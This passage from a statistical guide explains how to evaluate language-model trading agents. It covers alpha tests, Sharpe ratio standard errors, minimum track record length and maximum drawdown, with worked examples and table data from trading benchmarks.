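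A tester can check for timing skill by comparing the agent with a rule that keeps the share invested fixed at the agent's average. Jia and colleagues made a similar comparison. In one version of their system, the language model that analysed the economy also set the cash share, which was 5% on nearly all of 119 days. A fixed rule of 5% cash, with no calls to a model, gave a similar return. The uncertainty was too wide to rank the two, but the comparison gave no sign that the model's judgement added anything.

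Such a check needs many separate changes of exposure, in both rising and falling markets. An agent that sells everything just before a crash has made only one good call. A result from one market can also reverse in another. When Wang instructed one model to keep at least half its account in cash, its return was 24.3 percentage points higher in 2022 and 24.8 points lower in 2020.

### A test that assumes very little

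The t-statistic for alpha relies on returns that are roughly independent and that follow a bell curve, at least when averaged. A trader can choose a strategy whose returns meet neither condition, so Foster, Stine and Young propose a test that works for almost any pattern of returns.

Let W be the agent's wealth relative to a fair benchmark, starting at 1. An agent without skill cannot expect to beat a fair benchmark, so its W averages at most 1 over all possible market paths. If W can never fall below zero, the chance that this agent ends with W at k or more is at most 1/k, by Markov's inequality. If the chance were higher, those paths alone would contribute more than 1 to the average, and no path could be negative to offset them.

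*A Martingale Test for Alpha*, by Foster, Stine and Young, uses a stronger version that limits the chance that W *ever* reaches k during the window. If the agent switched to the benchmark as soon as its relative wealth reached k, its relative wealth would still be k or more at the end of the window, so the same limit of 1/k applies.

In the worked case, the benchmark is cash, which earns nothing, and k is 1.06. The limit is 1/1.06, or 94%, so an agent without skill could have up to a 94% chance of gaining 6% or more. This is not the probability that the agent has no skill. Measured against cash, Qwen's 22% gain in Season 1 of Alpha Arena gives a limit of 82%, and a trader without skill could have up to a 50% chance of doubling its money at some point. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the agent's relative wealth would have to grow 20-fold.

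The test has three conditions:

- **The account cannot fall below zero.** Foster and colleagues meet this condition by supposing that the account buys options as insurance against a total loss, and by deducting their cost.
- **The benchmark is fair.** They subtract the cash rate and the return due to beta, then compound what is left. Without skill, this remainder must average zero in each period, whatever happened before. If the agent earned a style return that the benchmark leaves out, it can pass without skill.
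- **A test that corrects for beta uses only the final value.** An agent could double its market exposure for the first half of the window and bet against the market equally hard in the second. Its overall beta would be about zero, which would disguise the early market gains as alpha. With US stocks from 1926 to 2010, such a fund would have grown 226-fold by mid-1968 without any skill. The stronger version is therefore safe only without a correction for beta.

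The test is conservative because the limit has to hold for every possible strategy, including one that multiplies the account by k with probability 1/k and otherwise loses everything. The limit is exact for that strategy but far too high for an agent with ordinary returns. If the returns in the worked case follow a bell curve, an agent without skill has a 29% chance of gaining 6% or more, compared with the limit of 94%. A gain of about 18% would then be significant at the 5% level, whereas the test requires 1,900%.

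Evidence from long records also looks weaker under this test. Foster and colleagues applied it to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, from November 1976 to December 2010. Berkshire's value grew 79-fold over that period, after subtracting the cash rate and the return due to beta. The test gives a limit of 1.3%, compared with a p-value of 0.005% from the ordinary t-test.

They recover most of the lost sensitivity by calculating what the account would have earned with leverage, which makes a steady advantage compound faster. For Berkshire, a range centred on three-fold leverage was enough. For the worked case at the 5% level, their formula gives about 22-fold leverage, at which a one-day fall of 4.5% would wipe out the account.

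## The Sharpe ratio

An agent can often raise its return just by making bigger bets, so testers also calculate how much it earned for the risk it took. In 1966 the economist William Sharpe proposed rating mutual funds by their average return divided by its standard deviation. Pav, in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, jokes that Sharpe guaranteed a renaming by calling it the "reward-to-variability" ratio. The usual formula is

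SR = m / s,

where m is the average of the daily returns minus the return on cash, r<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>, and s is the standard deviation of the same differences. Sharpe would have preferred to use predictions of return and volatility but saw no satisfactory way to get them, and so used past values. A measured ratio is therefore only an estimate of the agent's true ratio.

Testers usually state the ratio per year. Over q independent periods, the average return grows by a factor of q but the standard deviation by only √q, so the ratio grows by a factor of √q. In the worked case, the daily ratio is 0.20% / 2% = 0.10. Multiplying it by √252, or 15.9, for the 252 trading days in a year gives an annual ratio of about 1.6.

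Published Sharpe ratios are not all calculated this way. Cryptocurrencies trade every day of the year, so their daily ratios must be multiplied by √365 to annualize them, which gives a figure 20% higher than √252 would. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026), a benchmark of 12 trading policies, multiplies the ratio per step by √252, which gives an annual figure only if a step is one trading day. It also doesn't subtract the return on cash, which adds 0.4 to the ratio if cash earns 4% a year and the account's annual volatility is 10%.

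### Bet size and the ratio

If an agent can borrow at the cash rate, doubling every position doubles both its average return above cash and its volatility, so its Sharpe ratio stays the same. The repeated bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake has a ratio of 0.20 per bet whether the trader stakes 10% of the account or half of it, although the account grows with the smaller stake and shrinks with the larger one. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because its formula averages returns without compounding them, and oversized bets shrink the account through compounding.

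Uneven bets lower the ratio. If an agent is fully invested on a random half of the days and in cash on the rest, its ratio is about 29% lower than that of an agent that picks assets equally well but keeps a constant share invested. Pav estimates that changes in volatility typically lower a measured ratio by around 10%. The Sharpe ratio that Nof1 showed its models may therefore have discouraged uneven bets, but a model that always bet too much would have been shown about the same ratio as a cautious one.

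### The link to the t-statistic

The standard error of an average return is s/√n, so the Sharpe ratio per period needs only one more factor to become a t-statistic:

t = m / (s/√n) = √n × SR.

In the worked case, the t-statistic is √30 × 0.10, or 0.55. With 30 returns, it would have to exceed about 2.05 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to a measured annual Sharpe ratio of 5.9.

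This t-statistic tests whether the account earned more than cash on average, and an account can do that without any good decisions. In Agent Market Arena, buying Tesla and holding it for two months had a Sharpe ratio of 6.00. If Qian and colleagues annualised it in the usual way, the t-statistic over 42 trading days is about 2.4, which is statistically significant. This result shows that Tesla rose, and the best agent's ratio of 6.47 mostly reflects the same rise. To test the agent's decisions, a tester can subtract the benchmark portfolio's return from the agent's return, instead of subtracting the return on cash. Sharpe adopted this more general definition of the ratio in 1994.

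### The standard error

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived how far a measured ratio typically lies from the true one. (According to Pav, two statisticians had published an equivalent result about 60 years earlier.) The measured ratio can be wrong because the average return is off or because the standard deviation is off. If the returns are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the following holds approximately:

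- The average has a variance of σ²/n. An error in the average changes the ratio by 1/σ times that error.
- The standard deviation has a variance of σ²/(2n). An error in it changes the ratio by −SR/σ times that error.
- The two errors are independent, so their contributions to the variance of the ratio add up.

The variance of the ratio is therefore 1/n + SR²/(2n), and

standard error of SR = √[(1 + SR²/2) / n].

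Both SR and its standard error are per period. In the worked case, the standard error is √(1.005/30), or 0.183 per day, which annualizes to 2.9 when multiplied by √252. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 1.6, from about −4 to +7. The skilled agent's true ratio of 1 and the unskilled agent's true ratio of 0 are both near the middle of this range.

Uncertainty about the average return accounts for 99.5% of the variance here. For most daily data, the tester can ignore the other term, and the standard error of the annual ratio is then 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

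Mistaking a monthly Sharpe ratio for an annual one makes it look far more precise than it is. Benhamou (2018), in *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond*, calculates that a monthly ratio of 1 from 12 monthly returns has an interval of 0.21 to 1.79. That monthly ratio is equivalent to an annual ratio of about 3.5. An annual ratio of 1, also estimated from 12 monthly returns, has an interval of about −1 to +3.

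The table applies the simple rule to tests of different lengths.

| Test | Length | Standard error of the annual ratio | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | 17 days, trading every day | 4.6 | 18 |
| Worked case | 30 trading days | 2.9 | 11 |
| Agent Market Arena, stocks | 42 trading days | 2.4 | 10 |
| LiveTradeBench, stocks | 50 trading days | 2.2 | 9 |
| A one-year test | 252 trading days | 1.0 | 3.9 |

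The Sharpe ratios of the 21 agents in LiveTradeBench ranged from 0.60 to 2.64 in stocks, a gap smaller than one standard error. But agents that trade the same stocks on the same days share much of this error, so comparing two of them requires a different statistical test.

Two sets of results suggest that the formula is about right. Wang estimated intervals for 26 runs of about a year by bootstrapping, or recalculating the ratio on many random resamples of a run's returns. The median interval was 3.9 wide, the same as the formula's. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), an agent with a fixed strategy had Sharpe ratios of 1.55, −1.66 and 5.88 in three test periods in 2025. Their standard deviation is 3.8, and the formula gives 3.5 if each period lasted a month. Three repeats of each test differed much less, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.63, because every repeat used the same prices.

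### How long a test would need to be

An agent with a true annual Sharpe ratio of SR has an average t-statistic of SR × √years. If its true ratio is 1, the average reaches the significance threshold of 1.96 after about 3.8 years (1.96²). A test of that length has only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because t falls below its average about half the time. An 80% chance requires an average t of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which takes about 7.8 years.

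| True annual ratio | Time for an even chance of significance | Time for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 years | 31 years |
| 1 | 3.8 years | 7.8 years |
| 2 | 11.5 months | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 10.5 months |

A tester interested only in gains can use a one-sided test, which has a lower threshold of 1.645. Pav's rule of thumb for this test is that an even chance of significance takes about 2.7/SR² years. A fund manager whose investors run the test after one year needs a true ratio of about 1.65, which Pav considers very good, for an even chance of passing.

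After 30 days, the skilled agent has about a 5% chance of a significantly positive result under the two-sided test, compared with 2.5% for the unskilled agent. If one agent in ten were skilled, fewer than one in five of the significantly positive results would come from a skilled agent, so a significant result in such a short test would be weak evidence of skill.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, reaches a similar conclusion about strategies that language models design. Confirming a moderate edge in one that trades infrequently takes decades of new data or many separate bets.

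### Skewed, fat-tailed and correlated returns

Real returns often have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are more common than a bell curve implies. They can also be skewed, with large losses more common than large gains or the reverse. The corrected standard error, which Pav credits to Mertens, is

√{[1 − γ<sub>3</sub>SR + (γ<sub>4</sub> − 1)SR²/4] / n},

where γ<sub>3</sub> is the skewness and γ<sub>4</sub> the kurtosis, a measure of how fat the tails are. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, which gives Lo's formula again.

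This correction is small when the daily ratio is low and larger when it is high, so negative skewness and fat tails add the most uncertainty to high ratios. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, the standard error in the worked case rises from 2.9 to 3.1. At a daily ratio of 0.4, close to the best Tesla agent's, the same skewness and kurtosis raise the standard error by 28%.

Pav tested the formulas on simulated series of three years of daily returns. They worked fairly well for fat-tailed returns and for returns drawn from the S&P 500's history, but they led to many false conclusions when returns were strongly skewed. The correction does not fully solve this problem, because the skewness may not show up in the data. For example, a fund that secretly sells insurance can look safe for five years if nobody makes a claim.

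Serial correlation means that one day's return helps to predict the next day's. It is common in accounts that hold rarely traded assets, because an old price may take several days to catch up with the news. If ρ is the correlation between consecutive returns and fades geometrically over longer gaps, the true standard error is larger than the usual one by a factor of about

√[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)].

With a ρ of 0.1, this factor is 1.11, which lowers the t-statistic in the worked case from 0.55 to 0.50. A negative ρ raises the t-statistic.

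Serial correlation also changes the annual ratio. Lo showed that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 is correct only in very special circumstances. The general factor for converting a ratio per period to one for q periods is

q / √{q + 2[(q − 1)ρ<sub>1</sub> + (q − 2)ρ<sub>2</sub> + … + ρ<sub>q−1</sub>]},

where ρ<sub>k</sub> is the correlation between returns k periods apart. If all these correlations are zero, the factor is √q. If consecutive monthly returns have a correlation of 0.2 that fades geometrically, it is 2.88 instead of √12 = 3.46, so the usual method overstates the annual ratio by 20%. Lo found overstatements of up to 65% among hedge funds, and correcting them could change the funds' rankings dramatically.

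More flexible methods do not require the correlations to fade in a particular way. Wang used one of them, the Newey–West method, for the standard errors of alpha. Chen and Martin propose another in *Standard errors of risk and performance estimators for serially dependent returns* and report that it did considerably better than Newey–West in simulations.

### Twelve or thirty observations

Lo's formula and the corrections are approximations for large samples. Benhamou gives exact results for independent, normally distributed returns. These results use the t-distribution, which William Gosset developed for work with samples as small as three.

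The exact results differ from the approximations in two ways:

- **Bias.** Small samples exaggerate the ratio on average, by 7.5% with 12 returns and about 2.7% with 30. In the worked case, removing the bias lowers the annual ratio from 1.59 to about 1.55.
- **The threshold for significance.** It is 2.20 for 12 returns and 2.05 for 30. A tester who uses 1.96 will mistake luck for a real effect nearly 8% of the time with 12 returns, instead of 5%, and about 6% of the time with 30.

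Neither matters much in the worked case, where the exact 95% interval and the one from Lo's formula both run from −4.1 to +7.3 to one decimal place.

The corrections are less reliable in small samples, because the tester has to estimate their inputs from the same few returns. With 30 returns from a bell curve, the measured skewness is typically off by about 0.4 and the measured kurtosis by about 0.8. The measured serial correlation has a standard error of about 0.18, so a tester who finds a correlation of 0.1 cannot tell whether to raise or lower the Sharpe ratio's standard error. With 12 returns, the measured skewness (using the simplest formula) cannot go below about −3.0. If 11 of the returns are equal, it takes that value whether the twelfth is a loss of 5% or 50%.

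With so few returns, a tester can instead recalculate the standard error for several plausible values of skewness, kurtosis and serial correlation. If the conclusion changes with these values, the test is too short to support it.

### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio and the minimum track record

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado combined the ratio, the length of the record and the shape of the returns in one number, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio. In the form that Gencay gives, it is

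PSR = Φ{ (SR − SR\*) √(n − 1) / √[1 − γ<sub>3</sub>SR + (γ<sub>4</sub> − 1)SR²/4] },

where SR\* is the ratio the tester wants the agent to exceed and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. With SR\* at zero and bell-curve returns, the worked case gives about 70%.

This means that an agent with a true ratio of zero would show a ratio below 1.6 about 70% of the time. Despite the measure's name, it is not a 70% probability that the agent is skilled. In the worked case, a tester who started with a 10% probability of skill raised it only to 11% using Bayes' rule, which, unlike the first calculation, takes into account how rare skilled agents are.

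Solving the same formula for n gives the minimum track record length, the number of returns needed to reach a chosen level of confidence:

n = 1 + [1 − γ<sub>3</sub>SR + (γ<sub>4</sub> − 1)SR²/4] × [z / (SR − SR\*)]²,

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. In the worked case, exceeding zero takes 273 trading days, or about 13 months. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, it takes 305 days. Exceeding an annual ratio of 1 takes nearly eight years.

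The estimate of 273 days assumes that the measured ratio stays at 1.6 as the record grows, which is unlikely after only 30 days. If the ratio dropped to 1, the record needed to show that it exceeds zero would lengthen to about 680 days. It is therefore safer to plan a test around the smallest true ratio that would make the agent worth using than around an early result. A tester who has picked the best of many agents also needs a higher SR\*.

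### What the ratio cannot rule out

*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews language-model agents that handle the whole process from reading news to placing orders. Its conclusion, quoted by harbourfrontquant in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, objects to using "headline Sharpe numbers from short, in-cutoff windows" as evidence that an agent is ready for real use. "In-cutoff" means that the test period falls before the end of the model's training data.

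Ye and colleagues argue that the public evidence cannot yet separate predictive ability from five other explanations: knowledge of the future, costs omitted from the test, noise from short samples, stories fitted to past events, and beliefs the model brings from training. They add that three problems would remain even with a clean test. The confidence a model expresses in words is not a probability usable for trading, a model that explains a trade well may not execute it well, and a model's preferences can give the account undisclosed exposures. They propose six minimum reporting standards. They also recommend using language models only to extract information, with separate quantitative models for forecasting and other components for calibration, position size, risk and execution.

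The standard error addresses only one of the five explanations, short-sample noise. Gencay mixed ordinary strategies with one that could see future prices, and that one passed every statistical test with a Sharpe ratio of 35. A longer test would have made its result look even more certain. Tests for luck therefore cannot replace a check that no future data reached the agent.

### Why risk is easier to measure than reward

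A short test measures the volatility in the Sharpe ratio's denominator much more precisely than the average return in its numerator. For n normally distributed daily returns, the relative standard error of the measured volatility is about 1/√(2n), which is 13% after 30 days. The average daily return in the worked case is 0.20% with a standard error of 0.37%, a relative standard error of 183%.

Recording the account more often widens this gap. Robert Merton showed in 1980 that more frequent sampling improves the estimate of volatility but not the estimate of the average return. The logarithmic returns over a window add up to ln(v<sub>n</sub>/v<sub>0</sub>), so their daily average depends only on the first and last account values and the number of days. The values in between only help measure how much the account fluctuated. The table shows what ten readings a day would add in the worked case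 if the price moves were spread evenly over the day.

| | Measured value | 95% interval, one reading a day | 95% interval, ten readings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return per year, without compounding | 50% | −130% to +231% | −130% to +231% |
| Volatility per year | 32% | 25% to 43% | 29% to 35% |

A 30-day test can compare the risk of two agents fairly well. If one agent's daily volatility is 1% and another's is 2%, a standard statistical test will detect the difference about 96% of the time, assuming independent, normally distributed returns. Fat tails make volatility harder to measure. With a kurtosis of 10, the relative error of the estimate after 30 days is 27%. The estimate also reflects only the positions the agent took, and it leaves out rare losses that did not happen during the 30 days.

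Wang's experiments with prompts illustrate the difference. A GPT-5.6 Luna agent traded nine stocks and index funds over three periods of about a year, running twice in each period under each of ten changes to its prompt. Compared with the original prompt, nine of the ten changes measurably altered volatility, and none measurably altered the return. One change, an instruction to hold at least 30% cash when markets looked uncertain or risky, cut annual volatility by 10.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.9 to 16.5. The average return was 5.6 points lower, but the interval ran from 19.4 points lower to 4.5 points higher. These intervals are rough because each rests on only six pairs of runs, but they are enough to show that the instruction reduced volatility, though not whether it reduced the return.

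## Maximum drawdown

Maximum drawdown counts only falls and depends heavily on the order of good and bad days, whereas volatility ignores that order and counts unusually good days as risk along with bad ones. *Drawdown Control*, a chapter of a 2021 book on risk management, describes maximum drawdown as the worst outcome an investor could have had, buying at the peak and selling at the bottom.

If P<sub>t</sub> is the highest account value up to and including day t, the drawdown on that day is

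D<sub>t</sub> = (P<sub>t</sub> − v<sub>t</sub>) / P<sub>t</sub>,

and the maximum drawdown is the largest D<sub>t</sub> in the evaluation window. The table works this out for an account with six recorded values.

| Day | Account value | Highest value so far | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0% |
| 1 | $10,400 | $10,400 | 0% |
| 2 | $9,880 | $10,400 | 5.0% |
| 3 | $10,100 | $10,400 | 2.9% |
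| 4 | $9,672 | $10,400 | 7.0% |
| 5 | $10,300 | $10,400 | 1.0% |

The maximum drawdown is 7.0%, although the account was never more than 3.3% below its starting value and ended 3% above it.

### One extreme from one path

Only two of the six values, the peak on day 1 and the low on day 4, determine the maximum drawdown. The other four could change somewhat without affecting it. In *The Pros and Cons of Drawdown as a Statistical Measure of Risk*, Harding describes it as a basic weakness that maximum drawdown is a single number from a single string of data.

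Reordering the five daily returns would not change the total return, volatility or Sharpe ratio. The maximum drawdown, however, could range from 5.0%, if gains separated the two losing days, to 9.0%, if the losses were consecutive.

Maximum drawdown also depends on how often the tester values the account. Valuing it only on days 0, 2 and 4 would give a maximum drawdown of 3.3%, while using only days 1, 3 and 5 would give 2.9%. Goldberg and Mahmoud (2016), in *Drawdown*, cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the same afternoon. Daily closing values don't show that drawdown, however long the record is.

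Extending a test can raise the maximum drawdown but never lower it. *Modeling Maximum Drawdown Records with Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processe in Capital Markets* (Rubilar-Torrealba, Fermin and Torres, 2025) therefore treats it as a record, which stands until a larger fall breaks it. An agent tested for six months will usually have a larger maximum drawdown than an equally good one tested for six weeks.

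Maximum drawdown can depend more on the market's path than on anything the agent does, even when test periods are similar in length. Wang used three periods of about a year each, and the maximum drawdown of the same S&P 500 fund was 8.9% in 2026, 24.5% in 2022 and 33.7% in 2020.

### How large a drawdown chance produces

Suppose an unskilled agent's account follows a random walk, in which each day's return is independent of the others and averages zero. The gap between the account and its highest value so far starts at zero, moves up and down at random, and can't go below zero, like the absolute value of a random walk. For Brownian motion, which is a random walk observed continuously, the match is exact, so the maximum drawdown has the same distribution as the largest absolute value the walk reaches.

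That distribution has a known formula. If σ is the standard deviation of daily returns, n is the number of days, and returns add up without compounding, then

P(maximum drawdown ≤ x) = (4/π) Σ<sub>k=0,1,2,…</sub> [(−1)<sup>k</sup> / (2k + 1)] exp[−(2k + 1)²π²σ²n / (8x²)],

and the expected maximum drawdown is

σ√(πn/2) ≈ 1.25σ√n.

In the worked case, σ is 2% and n is 30, so the expected maximum drawdown for an unskilled agent is about 13.7%. For x = 9%, the first term is (4/π)e<sup>−1.83</sup>, or 0.205, and the later terms are negligible. About one unskilled agent in five would have a maximum drawdown of 9% or less.

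These figures assume continuous observation, but the worked case has one reading a day, which usually misses the exact peak and low. A standard correction adds about 1.17 daily standard deviations, here 2.3 percentage points, to x before using the formula. This doubles the chance of a recorded drawdown of 9% or less to about 40%. The figures for the skilled agent come from the same theory.

| | Unskilled agent | Skilled agent |
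|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum drawdown, observed continuously | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Chance of 9% or less, observed continuously | 20% | 29% |
| Chance of 9% or less, one reading a day | 40% | 51% |

Skill lowers the expected drawdown by 1.4 points, while chance typically moves it by 5.6 points. A tester who knows only that the drawdown was 9% or less should multiply the odds that the agent is skilled by 51/40, or about 1.27. By coincidence, the factor is the same for a tester who knows only that the agent made money.

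The tester can't multiply the odds by both factors, though, because under these assumptions the total return already contains all the evidence of skill. Among paths that end with a gain of 6%, a drawdown of any given size is as common for the skilled agent as for the unskilled one, so the 9% drawdown adds no further evidence. It could add some if the returns did not behave like a random walk, for example if losses tended to follow losses.

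### Longer records

Over longer periods, skill has a much larger effect on drawdown. *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion* (2004) gives the distribution of maximum drawdown for any drift, meaning the average return per unit of time. It also shows that the expected maximum drawdown grows with the square root of time if there is no drift, roughly with the logarithm of time if the drift is positive, and in proportion to time if the drift is negative.

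In the table, μ is the average annual return above cash, σ is the annual volatility and T is the number of years. The values in the last two columns are multiples of σ.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Expected maximum drawdown | After 4 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25σ√T | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | about (σ²/μ)[0.64 + ln(μ/σ) + ½ ln T] | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| −1 | about \|μ\|T + σ²/\|μ\| | 5 | 17 |

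(The formula for a positive drift is a long-run approximation and comes out slightly low at these lengths. Large values need converting, because the theory adds up logarithmic returns: a total fall of 100% in logarithmic terms is a loss of 63%.)

An account with positive drift usually recovers from a drawdown before the next one begins, so its maximum drawdown increases only after an unusually bad stretch. Without drift, an account has no such tendency to recover. This difference takes years to show, which is why the two agents in the worked case look so similar after 30 days.

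The link with time also complicates ratios that divide by the maximum drawdown. The Calmar ratio, popular among hedge funds, is the annual return divided by the maximum drawdown. In the worked case it is 50%/9%, or about 5.6. For an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, the Calmar ratio would fall by about a third between the 4th and 16th years, only because the expected maximum drawdown rises from 1.4 to 2.1 volatilities. *Maximum Drawdown* (Magdon-Ismail and Atiya, 2004) proposes scaling laws that make such ratios comparable between records of different lengths.

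### What a drawdown does establish

Some conclusions from maximum drawdown need no probability model or standard error. If the owner's mandate sets a loss limit of 10% and the account falls by 12%, the agent has broken the limit. The breach may have been bad luck, but the owner set the limit to control losses, whatever their cause.

A drawdown can also reveal risk that the final return does not show. DeepSeek finished Season 1 of Alpha Arena with a gain of about 5%, but according to Ross, its balance a week earlier was more than double its starting amount, so its drawdown was at least 48%.

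A fall of that size in a week points to leverage or a very concentrated position. Someone who held the six coins without borrowing could have lost 48% only if the coins had fallen that far. Leverage can also make a drawdown permanent. Goldberg and Mahmoud point out that an investor trading with borrowed money may have to sell at the bottom of the market and miss the recovery.

A small drawdown does not show that the risk was small, since some strategies have almost no drawdown until they collapse. The agent may also have taken a large risk that happened to pay off immediately, as Claude did with its leveraged bitcoin purchase in Alpha Arena.

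### Lower drawdown without better choices

An agent needs no forecast to roughly halve its maximum drawdown. It can move half its account into cash, which halves each daily gain and loss.

Wang tested an instruction to hold at least 30% cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. The instruction lowered volatility and cut the agent's maximum drawdown by 9.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 14.5. The agent's average share in stocks fell by 30.3 points, and it fell in all six pairs of runs. Holding different stocks changed the agent's summed daily returns by −1.1 points, so its choice of stocks did not improve.

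Cruder instructions reduced the drawdown even more. Telling the agent to keep at least 30% of the account in cash at all times cut it by 12.7 points, and raising the minimum to 50% cut it by 18.4 points. Neither instruction measurably changed the return over the three periods together.

Another of Wang's changes, showing the agent six headlines per stock instead of three, cut its drawdown by 4.5 points without measurably changing its share in stocks. The extra information may have helped, but the interval for the reduction ran from 0.2 to 9.9 points and Wang tried ten changes, so the result could easily be chance.

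A tester can compare an agent with a fixed mix of cash and the benchmark portfolio to see whether it did more than hold cash. Wang's agents held an average of 44% in stocks in 2022. Keeping a constant 44% in the index fund would have led to a maximum drawdown of about 11%, so an agent's drawdown had to be smaller than that to show that it did more than hold cash.

Sometimes an agent earns more than a mix of shares and cash with the same drawdown. The best Tesla agent in Agent Market Arena had a maximum drawdown that was 69% of the drawdown from buying and holding. Someone who put 69% of their money in Tesla shares and kept the rest in cash would have had about the same drawdown and a return of about 32%, while the agent returned 40.83%. This is some evidence of good timing, but it comes from one stock over two months, and from the best of 20 agents.

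### Dismissing a manager after a drawdown

Investors often withdraw their money from a fund once its drawdown passes a threshold, and the owner of a trading agent could use the same rule to decide when to switch it off. Investors who follow this rule can dismiss a skilled manager (a false alarm) or keep an unskilled one (a miss).

*Drawdowns* (Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020) uses simulation to estimate how often managers reach a given drawdown. LeCompte's *Maximum Drawdown as Portfolio/Strategy Performance Metric* summarises the figures for a manager with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and an annual volatility of 10%. Over ten years, this manager has a 97.1% chance of a drawdown of at least 10%, a 43.0% chance of at least 20%, and a 9.9% chance of at least 30%.

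The random-walk theory matches these figures to within half a point after adjusting for compounding and monthly valuation, so we can use it for other managers and periods. The next table shows the chance that a manager with 10% volatility reaches a 20% drawdown.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Within 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 30% | 54% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 11% | 21% | 43% |
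| 1 | under 1% | 3% | 5% | 12% |

Under a 20% drawdown limit, almost no managers are dismissed in the first year, and 98% of unskilled managers remain. After ten years, 84% of unskilled managers have been dismissed, but so have 43% of managers with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is respectable for a fund. With a tighter limit, unskilled managers would be dismissed sooner, but so would more skilled ones.

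False alarms are more common with real returns than with independent, normally distributed ones. When van Hemert and colleagues used the actual monthly returns of US stocks since 1926, the chance of a 20% drawdown over ten years rose from 43% to 55%. Losing streaks also make drawdowns more likely. According to LeCompte, a correlation of 0.1 between consecutive monthly returns has about the same effect on drawdowns as lowering the Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 0.4.

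A short test separates agents much less well. In the worked case, a 9% limit with one reading a day would dismiss about 60% of unskilled agents within 30 days, and about 49% of skilled ones. Landriault, Li and Zhang (2014), in *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes*, give a formula for the average time until an account first reaches a drawdown of size a:

average time = (σ²/2μ²)[exp(2μa/σ²) − 1 − 2μa/σ²],

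or a²/σ² if there is no drift. With continuous observation, a 9% limit stops the unskilled agent after 20 trading days on average and the skilled one after 25. A 20% limit stops them after 100 and 159 days. Under the random-walk assumptions, every agent breaches any such limit eventually, however skilled it is, so a limit that never changes will in the end dismiss everyone.

**Setting the limit by the Sharpe ratio.** Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, suggest basing the limit on the Sharpe ratio (SR) the manager is supposed to have. They calculate that, after ten years, the current drawdown has a 5% chance of being deeper than about 1.5/SR times annual volatility, and a 5% chance of being longer than about 2.14/SR² years. For a true Sharpe ratio of 1, these limits are about 1.5 times annual volatility and a little over two years.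 With the volatility of the worked case, such an agent could be about 38% below its peak and still be within the normal range.

The formulas from Rej and colleagues are less accurate for low Sharpe ratios. The exact result for a manager with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is a 5% chance of being in a drawdown that has lasted seven years or more. Rej and colleagues, who work at an investment firm, believe that both managers and investors underestimate how long and deep normal drawdowns can be.

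Their test can't distinguish bad luck from an overestimated Sharpe ratio, as they acknowledge. The 5% applies only to a check on one fixed date, and an owner who checked continuously would get far more false alarms. A manager with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 70% chance of a drawdown of at least 1.5 times volatility at some point in ten years.

Bailey and López de Prado derive a "triple penance rule", by which recovery from a drawdown takes three times as long as the fall. After t years, a manager unlucky enough to do worse than 95% of equally skilled managers has a total return of μt − 1.645σ√t. This return reaches its lowest point at t = (1.645σ/2μ)² and gets back to zero at four times that t. For a Sharpe ratio of 1, the fall lasts about eight months and the recovery another two years. An owner who stops the agent at the bottom misses any recovery, but waiting may not help, because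 the agent may be unskilled.

**When a drawdown rule helps.** These calculations all assume that skill never changes. Under that assumption, *Strategic Risk Management*, the book that contains the chapter on drawdown control, favors a rule based on total return because it uses the whole record. A rule based on drawdown does better when managers can lose their skill, because it gives more weight to results since the last peak. The book lists market changes and competitors using the same strategy among the reasons skill might fade. Both could affect a trading agent, and its developer might also replace the underlying model.

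Some evidence also links maximum drawdown to skill. *Maximum Drawdown as Predictor of Mutual Fund Performance and Flows* (Yan and Riley, 2022) found that funds with small drawdowns tended to keep having small ones. Among funds with relatively strong past performance, those with relatively small drawdowns later had an average alpha of 2.40% a year. In a simple random walk, drawdown adds no information beyond the return, so this result suggests that real drawdowns contain information the model leaves out. An effect of this size can show up in an average across many funds, but chance would hide it in the record of any one fund, let alone in six weeks of trading by one agent.

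### Conditional expected drawdown

The realised maximum drawdown is one draw from a distribution of drawdowns that could have happened. Goldberg and Mahmoud propose measuring the bad end of that distribution instead. Their conditional expected drawdown is the average maximum drawdown in the worst cases:

CED<sub>α</sub> = E[MDD | MDD > DT<sub>α</sub>],

where MDD is the maximum drawdown over a period of fixed length and DT<sub>α</sub> is the threshold that it stays below with probability α.

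For the unskilled agent in the worked case, observed continuously, the 30-day drawdown exceeds the 90% threshold of about 21.5% one time in ten. The average drawdown in those cases, called the conditional expected drawdown, is 25.6%. These figures are more useful to an owner deciding what to prepare for than the 9% drawdown that happened to occur.

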